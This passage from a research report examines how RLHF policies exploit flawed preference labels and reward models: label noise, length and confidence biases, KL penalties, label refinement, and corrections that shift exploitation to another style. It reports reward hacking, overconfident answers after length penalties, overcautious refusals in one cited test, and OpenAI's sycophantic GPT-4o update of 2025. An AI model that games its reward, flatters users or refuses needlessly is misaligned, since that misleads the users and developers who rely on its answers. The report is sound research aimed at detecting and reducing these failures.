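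Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow in proportion to log pM. A budget that grows more slowly wastes some of the information in the labels, and one that grows faster risks overoptimization. This advice is more useful for adjusting a limit than for setting one, because developers do not know p, a stylized measure of how well labels on one prompt carry over to another. The ceiling is also higher than what the paper shows to be achievable. To prove that a policy can get close, they compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses and then select from the resulting ranking, which achieves roughly σ√(2 · min(K, log(p√(2M)))). With p at 0.1 and 100,000 comparisons, log(p√(2M)) is 3.8 and log pM is 9.2, so the theory leaves a wide range of sensible budgets. It is more precise about changes, since ten times as many labels justify between 1.2 and 2.3 more nats.

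Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and paired them off, giving 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, adding prompts as the dataset grew. After training, they optimized against each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, either by best-of-n or by reweighting the responses according to the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective. For each dataset size, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any optimization strength.

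The peak gold reward grew roughly in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, trained on clean labels and tested with best-of-n, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. With noisy labels, it explained around 95 percent. Those runs simulated raters who erred more often on close pairs, and 33.6 percent of the labels differed from the clean ones. Log M fitted the smallest proxy about as well as √(log M) did, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness.

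These results cover the number of labels and random noise, but Aouad and colleagues did not vary stylistic bias, and their theory assumes that labels follow the gold reward apart from noise. With biased raters, the ceiling applies to q + bs instead of quality. The noisy runs did not include the 4-billion-parameter proxy. No run trained a policy, so optimization could only choose among responses the reference policy had already written.

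### Experiments that vary label quality and the KL penalty

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) give the most direct comparison of the two remedies. They trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO on summaries and dialogue, using an 11-billion-parameter gold model to supply labels and judge the results. They corrupted up to half of the labels by flipping them uniformly at random, making errors more likely on close pairs, or adding normally distributed noise to the gold scores.

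When the error rate was below 30 percent, raising it by ten percentage points lowered the policy's win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Raising λ above its initial value of 0.5 did not restore the lost win rate, and on summaries it sometimes made the results worse.

Filtering worked better. Gao, Alon and Metzler kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality and did not replace the pairs they removed, so labelling costs stayed constant across the comparison. A confidence threshold of 0.8 removed more than half the data but still improved the policy under the two kinds of noise that mostly affect close pairs. It did not help against uniform flips, which are as common on clear-cut pairs as on close ones. However, the filter used the gold model's scores, which a real developer doesn't have.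 A filter based on a learned reward model would make more mistakes and could share that model's style biases.

Two other studies found that a stronger penalty does help when labels are poor. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested three levels of feedback quality across a range of KL coefficients (λ). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on school-level math, using comparisons from a 2-billion-parameter model, from an oracle that knew the answers, or half from each. With the oracle, a smaller λ consistently improved results. With the small model's feedback, a smaller λ made the policy worse, and only a narrow range of strong penalties produced any improvement after four rounds. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), a model judged its own answers to create the preference pairs. The trained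 model solved 5.06 percent of problems on the first attempt with λ at 0.1 and 13.56 percent with λ at 5, which was still worse than supervised fine-tuning alone.

Part of the disagreement may come from the starting point, since a λ of 0.5 is already a stronger penalty than the usual 0.1. The kind of label error probably matters too. If raters are only inconsistent, the labels understate the true differences in reward, and by Kruzhilov's formula a developer who wants the same policy should use a smaller DPO coefficient. A weak model that judges math problems is likely to repeat the same mistakes, so the policy can learn to exploit them, and a stronger penalty limits how far it does so. Stylistic bias is also repeatable, so results from weak judges are a better guide to it than results from randomly flipped labels. However, none of these studies matched its runs by measured KL divergence.

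Loosening the penalty cannot make up for random errors either. It can undo the shrinkage in reward differences, but it cannot replace the information lost to wrong labels. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, trained a small model to write positive film reviews. Flipping 10 or 30 percent of the labels made KL divergence grow more slowly over the same amount of training, as one would expect if noise shrinks the reward differences. With 40 percent flipped, a smaller λ did not restore the performance that clean labels gave.

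*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) is the closest experiment on stylistic bias. It varied how often the preferred response was the longer one, and trained policies to reproduce a reward model's score differences instead of fitting the labels directly. This method clearly beat both DPO and IPO when more than 60 percent of the labels favoured the longer response. But the gold model also tended to score longer outputs higher, so some of the measured improvement may have come from padding.

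### Revising the demonstrations instead

Preference labels are only one source of error in training. The reference policy usually learns from demonstrations (example answers written by people or models), which can also be poor. Wu and colleagues found that the best λ fell as the quality of the demonstrations fell. When all of them were low quality, a λ of 0.01 did better than 0.1, because a poor reference policy needs to change a lot. This makes the limit hard to set when demonstrations and comparisons are both unreliable, since poor demonstrations require a looser limit and poor comparisons may require a tighter one.

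Ye and colleagues propose a solution called iterative label refinement, which revises the demonstrations rather than the preference labels. Each round splits the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tunes a separate model on each. Each model then answers the prompts in the half it was not trained on, so that it cannot repeat memorized mistakes. A rater compares every new answer with the existing demonstration, and preferred answers replace the old ones, up to 15 percent of the dataset per round. Finally, a fresh copy of the pretrained model learns from the revised demonstrations.

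The policy never optimizes against a learned reward, so there is no KL coefficient to tune. The policy can also move further from the original fine-tuned model than it would under DPO. As long as raters choose the better answer more than half the time, the demonstrations should improve on average.

They compared the method with DPO in four settings where a smaller model supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons:

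| Task | Supervisor | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| School-level math | 2 billion parameters | 7 billion |
| School-level math | 7 billion | 70 billion |
| Database queries | 2 billion | 70 billion |
| Safe instruction following | 2 billion | 7 billion |

Label refinement did better in all four, while DPO improved on supervised fine-tuning little or not at all and sometimes lowered performance. The differences were moderate. On math with the 7-billion-parameter model, the results of both methods across all rounds fell within about four percentage points of each other. Label refinement needed the comparisons, because replacing demonstrations with model answers without asking a rater made the model worse. When an oracle made the comparisons, the accuracy of the revised demonstrations approached or exceeded that of a model trained on correct ones.

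Ye and colleagues also tested label refinement with people who supplied demonstrations and comparisons for a 70-billion-parameter model under a time limit. In about 20 percent of cases, the participants were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better than the human one. After two rounds, label refinement again beat DPO, which Ye and colleagues had run with values of λ from 0.01 to 1.

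These experiments support improving the data when supervision is weak, but they do not show that the method prevents style exploitation. The math and database tasks had checkable answers, and instruction following was judged by GPT-4o, which may itself favour long responses. Raters who favour length would accept long replacements more readily than short ones. The demonstrations would gradually lengthen, and a KL penalty in any later stage would hold the policy close to a model that already pads its answers.

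With careful raters, revising demonstrations could work in the other direction. Shapira and colleagues show that optimization amplifies a feature less when the reference policy rarely produces it. In the sleep example with λ at 0.5, if better demonstrations cut the reference policy's share of long answers from 20 to 2 percent, the trained policy's share would fall from 58 to 10 percent with the same biased reward. Nobody tested this in these experiments, and the revised demonstrations would also suppress long answers where they are useful.

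### Which remedy to fund first

An audit of the labels estimates how much of their error is random and how much is stylistic, but it cannot show how the reward model behaves on responses outside its training data. To test that, the developer can have experts compare pairs of responses from the reference policy and pairs from the trained policy. If the reward model agrees with the experts on the reference policy's pairs but much less on the trained policy's, and the labels show little stylistic bias, most of the reward model's error comes from responses outside its training data.

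Suppose the developer has 20,000 comparisons, an ordinary rater costs $1 per label, and an expert judgement costs $10. These prices are consistent with Lambert's estimates for 2026.

If the label errors are mostly random, the developer should spend on more labels, after checking that the KL limit isn't holding the policy back. The check requires one more training run with a looser limit and about 400 comparisons to evaluate it, so it costs $400 plus computation. If quality rises, the old limit was too tight; otherwise, the labels are the likelier constraint. With a quarter of the labels flipped, matching 20,000 clean comparisons takes another 60,000, which cost $60,000. If p is 0.1 and the rough bound applies to the equivalent number of clean labels, these extra comparisons raise the ceiling by about 11 percent.

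Choosing prompts carefully may cost much less. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) used a reward model to find the prompts on which preferences between responses vary most. Training on the selected 10 percent of the human labels gave a length-controlled win rate of 34.3 percent, compared with 32.5 percent for training on all of them. A developer who selected prompts this way before paying raters could save most of the labelling budget, although a reward model that favours length might pick prompts where the responses differ mainly in length. Buying the extra 60,000 labels from a model judge would cost under $600 but risks replacing random errors with errors that many labels share.

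The main objection is that human error is rarely uniform. According to Pan and colleagues, complex or ambiguous prompts typically produce more disagreement, so an overall error rate can be misleading. Mistakes between two nearly equal responses do little harm, and filtering out close pairs can remove many of them. Uneven errors change the diagnosis only if they consistently favour one style. The developer can check this by comparing error rates when the longer response wins with those when the shorter one wins, separately for easy and hard prompts.

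If the label error is mostly stylistic, the money should go to better judgements, since more labels from the same raters would leave the bias in place. The developer can first test new rater conditions. Detecting a ten-point change in length bias takes about 2,400 labels, which cost $2,400, and expert judgements of the 1,200 pairs cost another $12,000. If the new conditions work, relabelling the whole dataset costs $20,000. Tightening the KL limit would be cheaper, but in the toy model no limit can achieve results as good as those possible with half the bias.

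Label-side fixes can make a reward model worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected responses made the reward model less accurate and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted a longer answer. Balancing removes the link between length and preference even when the longer answer is better. Careful relabelling should keep the link in those cases, and a test set that includes such prompts would show whether it does.

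A developer who cannot afford to relabel can correct the reward model instead. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) added a term to reward-model training that discourages dependence on length. Across a range of training settings, the resulting policies did better than those trained on an ordinary reward with a length penalty subtracted. This is a reasonable first step when the audit identifies one measurable feature, but it is less suitable for tone, which is harder to measure.

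When most of the error is out-of-range, the developer should limit optimization first, because the limit takes effect immediately and the reward is least reliable on the outputs that training moves the policy toward. Evaluating five checkpoints with 400 comparisons each costs $2,000. Next, the developer should collect new labels on the policy's own outputs. In simulations by Wolf and colleagues, 1,000 new comparisons per round were enough to reduce overoptimization, and human raters would charge about $1,000 for that many.

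A limit on optimization leaves the reward model's errors in place and gives up real improvements. That is a good reason to treat the limit as temporary and raise it after each round of fresh labels, provided expert evaluations support the change. Good coefficients are also hard to find and do not transfer, as the DPO experiments show, but early stopping within a single run avoids much of the search.

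Most audits will find a mixture of problems. When the labels are both noisy and stylistically biased, the developer should reduce the bias before the noise, because removing the noise first would strengthen optimization towards the biased reward. If the developer can fix only the noise, they should raise λ at the same time to keep the KL divergence at its previous level until experts have compared the new policy with the old one.

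## Checking that style exploitation has fallen and not moved

After cleaning the labels or correcting the reward, a developer needs to know whether the trained policy relies less on style. Tests of the reward model cannot show this, because they use fixed pairs of responses, usually written by other models, while training steers the policy towards whatever the new reward scores highest. A reward model can stop favouring length on every test pair, and the policy trained with it can still exploit a confident tone.

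*Reward Bias Substitution*, by Lamparth and colleagues, is named for a failure in which correcting one feature of the reward leads the policy to exploit a related one.

### How removing one style can increase another

Adding a second style to the toy model shows the mechanism. Suppose quality, length and confidence are jointly normal under the reference policy, only quality has true value, and the proxy reward is

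r = quality + 0.5 · length + 0.5 · confidence

The exact solution then moves the average of every feature by

(1/λ) · Cov(feature, r)

If the developer removes the length term, each feature's average changes by −(0.5/λ) · Cov(feature, length), where Cov is the covariance over the reference policy's own responses. With λ at 0.5, the change is minus the feature's covariance with length.

Confident answers can be shorter because they leave out caveats. Confidence then covaries negatively with length, so removing the reward for length makes the policy more confident. Some reward models also favour answers without caveats. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of answers about law, policy and compliance, where a language model had removed the caveats from one answer in each pair. Six usually preferred the original answer, but the other two preferred it in only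 40 and 21 percent of pairs.

Raising λ avoids this problem in the toy model because a tighter limit shrinks every change by the same proportion. This is an advantage over correcting a single feature, but it may not hold in practice, judging by the tightly limited policies that Rafailov and colleagues trained.

### The possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues compare the policies trained before and after a correction, keeping λ the same. They check for changes in true quality and in the average of any unwanted feature other than the one the correction targeted.

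| True quality | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A separate category covers corrections whose outcome depends on the data used to estimate them. For example, a length correction might succeed when fitted to human labels but overcorrect when fitted to a model judge's labels.

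The right-hand column counts a change in either direction, so a length correction that also reduced flattery would count as a contaminated success. A developer should look at the direction of each change as well as the category.

### Why scores on fixed data cannot separate the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on fixed data can reliably distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This includes ranking accuracy, win rates on fixed pairs, correlation with length and any combination of them. The result holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the data.

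The proof keeps the data, the reward model, the correction and λ the same and varies only the reference policy. To illustrate this with the toy model, let the three features be independent with variance 1 in the fixed data. Removing the length term then raises the reward model's accuracy on pairs from 80 to 85 percent. The table shows the results for four reference policies in which length also has variance 1 but is related differently to the other features.

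| Outcome | Cov(quality, length) | Cov(confidence, length) | Change in length | Change in quality | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | −0.3 | 0 | −1 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Contaminated success | −0.3 | −0.4 | −1 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Harmful substitution | +0.3 | −0.4 | −1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Overcorrection | +0.3 | 0 | −1 | −0.3 | 0 |

The developer sees the same improvement in accuracy and the same drop in answer length in every row. Quality rises if the reference policy tends to pad its worse answers, and falls if its longer answers contain more substance.

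A more encouraging companion result shows that measuring true quality and every unwanted feature in both policies' outputs is enough to identify the outcome. In practice, a developer has only estimates of quality and an incomplete list of those features.

The impossibility proof shows that scores on fixed data can mislead, but not how often they do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models trained on labels with different amounts of noise. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of fixed pairs, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n performance and 0.61 with PPO performance. Fixed pairs are therefore useful for rejecting bad reward models before training. Drawing the pairs from the reference policy would help further by revealing the covariances in the toy model, but strong optimization favours responses too rare to appear in a modest sample.

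### A length penalty that made answers overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues also looked for substitution in real training runs. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several responses to each prompt relative to one another, to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. Training lasted 600 steps, with a KL coefficient of 0.02. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in the response, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

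They then tested the policies on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers. On TriviaQA, each policy also stated the probability that its answer was correct.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
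| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The runs without a penalty stayed close to the starting model on TriviaQA, so the length penalty, not RLHF in general, caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the strongest penalty a success.

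Accuracy fell more clearly than confidence rose. Between no penalty and the strongest one, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, and falling accuracy accounted for 15 of them. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution because confidence rose significantly and reward models are known to favour it. However, they did not test whether the reward model favoured confidence in these policies' outputs. The penalty may instead have damaged the answers directly and slightly raised confidence as a side effect.

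The runs also used the same KL coefficient but were not matched on measured KL divergence, so some policies may have moved further from the reference model than others. Results also varied widely between seeds. With the strongest penalty, the 95 percent interval for TriviaQA accuracy ran from 29 to 52 percent, so a single run could have looked almost harmless or far worse.

Flattery did not increase noticeably, at least as measured by how often the policy gave up a correct answer when challenged. Lamparth and colleagues describe another team's test of the same kind of penalty, in which quality still declined late in training and the remaining exploitation took the form of overcautious refusals. A developer therefore cannot assume that every length penalty will lead to overconfidence.

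### Corrections that remove one style from the reward

A length penalty deducts the same amount per token from every response's reward, whether or not the tokens are useful. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate length from quality inside the reward model. The model has two output layers, or heads, whose scores add up to the full reward during training on preference labels. An extra loss pushes one head's scores to correlate with length and the other's not to. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality head alone.

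On a set of human-ranked conversations, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01, while overall accuracy dropped only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. The small overall drop hides larger changes in opposite directions:

| Reward model | Accuracy when raters chose the longer response | Accuracy when raters chose the shorter response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
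| Quality head alone | 82.4% | 45.4% |

Raters chose the longer response in 66 percent of the test pairs. These figures imply that the ordinary reward model picked the longer response about 78 percent of the time and the quality head about 73 percent. The quality head therefore still picked the longer response more often than the raters did, even though its scores had almost no correlation with length. The correlation can miss this preference because it pools responses to different prompts, whereas training compares responses to the same prompt.

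GPT-4 scored policies trained on the corrected reward above those trained on the ordinary reward at almost every length, and eight student raters agreed when comparing policies with similar average lengths. With the ordinary reward, a larger KL coefficient kept answers short but lowered GPT-4's scores. On this evidence, correcting the reward worked better than limiting optimization. Chen and colleagues did not report confidence or flattery, so their results don't show whether style exploitation fell overall or partly moved to those traits.

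Length balancing changes the preference data instead, so that longer responses win no more often than shorter ones. Lamparth and colleagues summarize how it worked for Singhal and colleagues on three datasets:

| Dataset | Loss of reward-model accuracy (points) | Correlation of reward with length | Win rate against ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 8.9 | 0.72 → −0.13 | Not reported |
| Stack Exchange | 8.1 | 0.55 → −0.09 | 57% |
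| Synthetic dialogue | 6.9 | 0.67 → 0.62 | 44% |

The same correction helped the policy on one dataset but hurt it on another, where it hardly reduced the reliance on length. On WebGPT, it left the reward model at 52.6 percent accuracy, barely above chance, and the win rate is missing because optimization against that reward failed.

A third approach adjusts the scores of a finished reward model. One published method fits a smooth curve of reward against length across many prompts and subtracts it from the scores. Lamparth and colleagues retested it with five reward models, each choosing the best of 64 responses to a prompt. Across all prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among responses to the same prompt, it rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and the correlation went from positive to negative for three of the five reward models. Selecting by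 the adjusted rewards instead of the original ones slightly lowered length-controlled win rates for two reward models, slightly raised them for two and barely changed them for one. On school-level math problems, the share of one reward model's selections that were correct fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

Lamparth and the co-authors also retested the method from *One Bias After Another*, which removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation. It reduced the correlation within prompts for all five reward models and improved win rates for four. Lamparth and two of the co-authors helped develop the method, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

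Liu and colleagues remove several directions at once, each linked to a different kind of exploit. Their reward models then scored the sound answer higher 21 percentage points more often, on average across the targeted exploits. The side effects varied a lot. For one 3-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on a hard set of fixed pairs rose from 32 to 64 percent for chat but fell from 36 to 29 percent for math. Because these comparisons use fixed pairs, they don't show what an optimized policy would do.

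### What 30 published papers measured

Few researchers have checked whether models start exploiting another feature when one bias is corrected. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to confirm success as the survey defined it. For five methods, the original papers or later retests showed that true quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve papers reported better policies but did not measure a stated set of other unwanted features. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality.

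The 30 corrections did not necessarily fail. The twelve with better policies may well have succeeded, and some of them tracked length or refusals. But none of the papers measured the policy's confidence, although confidence is an obvious style for a policy to exploit after a length correction.

### Could cleaner labels also shift the pressure?

Cleaner preference labels could, in principle, move style exploitation from length to another feature. The formula for the toy model depends only on how the reward changes, so persuading raters to ignore length would have the same effect as subtracting the length term from the reward afterwards. If those raters still favoured confident answers, the policy's answers could become more confident.

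Broader improvements to rating conditions should be less likely to move exploitation from one style feature to another. Raters who have time to check facts are less likely to reward either padding or unjustified confidence, so several biases may shrink together. An instruction about length alone is closer to a length penalty, because it targets only one bias.

Both predictions are untested. Lamparth and colleagues expect fixed data to be equally unreliable for judging changes to the training data, but their proof does not cover that case and they ran no experiment with relabelled data. A direct test would have a group of ordinary raters and a group of unhurried raters label the same pairs, train a policy on each set of labels, and compare how confident, flattering and long the policies' responses are.

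### A checking procedure

The audit of the labels before training identifies which styles raters favour. After training, the developer needs to examine the policy's own answers to new prompts, including some that require long answers and some factual questions with known answers.

The old and new policies should have the same KL divergence from the reference policy. As with cleaner labels, using the same λ is not enough, because the correction also changes the strength of optimization. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) found that a fixed coefficient gave different divergences for models of different sizes, and instead held the divergence at a target of 0.15. A first check that needs less compute is to run best-of-n with the old and new rewards on the same samples. For long free-form answers, using the same n keeps the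 divergence about equal.

Training the corrected policy to the same KL divergence as the uncorrected one can itself increase the remaining styles. If the three features in the toy model are independent, removing the length term frees part of the KL budget. Using that part raises the policy's gains in quality and confidence by about 10 percent each. A small rise in confidence alongside better answers is therefore not a reason to reject a correction.

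The developer then measures length, formatting, confidence, flattery and correctness in both policies. To check confidence, the developer can prompt each policy for the probability that each of its factual answers is correct, and compare those probabilities with how often the answers are correct. Raters should also look for missing caveats in ordinary answers, since the wording may sound more certain than the probability.

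Flattery needs more than one test, because a check that uses only one could miss a change. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 model responses to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. When the same models gave a separate one-word verdict on who was at fault, siding with the poster had no reliable link with response length. The two measures agreed on only 72 percent of responses.

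Next, unhurried expert raters compare the two policies' answers in pairs of similar length and formatting. Matching is safer than a statistical adjustment. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, a widely used test in which a model judges the answers, estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. Yet one model's adjusted win rate ranged from 23 to 29 percent when researchers changed only how long it was told to make its answers. The adjustment also doesn't correct for confidence or flattery.

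Style-matched pairs leave out the prompts on which the policies differ most in style. If the old policy padded every simple answer, few of those answers would have a match. The developer should therefore add a random sample of unmatched pairs. With 400 comparisons in each sample, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. At $10 per expert judgement, the two samples cost $8,000.

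The table shows how three outcomes might look at the same KL divergence, using illustrative figures.

| Measure | Old policy | Success | Harmful substitution | Overcorrection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (words) | 320 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Answers with lists or headings | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| False beliefs endorsed | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
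| Factual answers correct | 60% | 66% | 52% | 52% |
| Expert win rate against the old policy | – | 57% | 43% | 43% |

If the result looks like overcorrection, the developer can apply only a quarter, half or three-quarters of the correction. If one of these improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, length was correlated with useful information, and the developer needs a correction that separates useful detail from padding. If the result looks like substitution, the developer needs expert labels on the style that increased, or a correction that covers both styles.

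Finally, the developer repeats the comparison from a second reference policy, preferably from another model family, because the same correction can succeed with one policy and fail with another. The developer also needs to run several random seeds, given how much accuracy varied between runs with the same length penalty. Even then, a good result covers only the styles on the list, and the best way to notice others is to read a sample of answers without a checklist.

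### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that testing the policy's own outputs is not enough if the tests measure the wrong thing. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

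The user trial that supported the update relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, which are much like the signal the new reward introduced. If users like agreement, it will score well on both the reward and the trial.

None of OpenAI's release evaluations for the April update to GPT‑4o tracked sycophancy, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly check for it. Expert testers had doubts about the model, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial had liked it. The release finished on 25 April, and by the 27th OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

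Testing whether the final combined model endorsed false beliefs or bad decisions would have been much more likely to catch the problem than another user trial. OpenAI has since said it is adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and will block a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.
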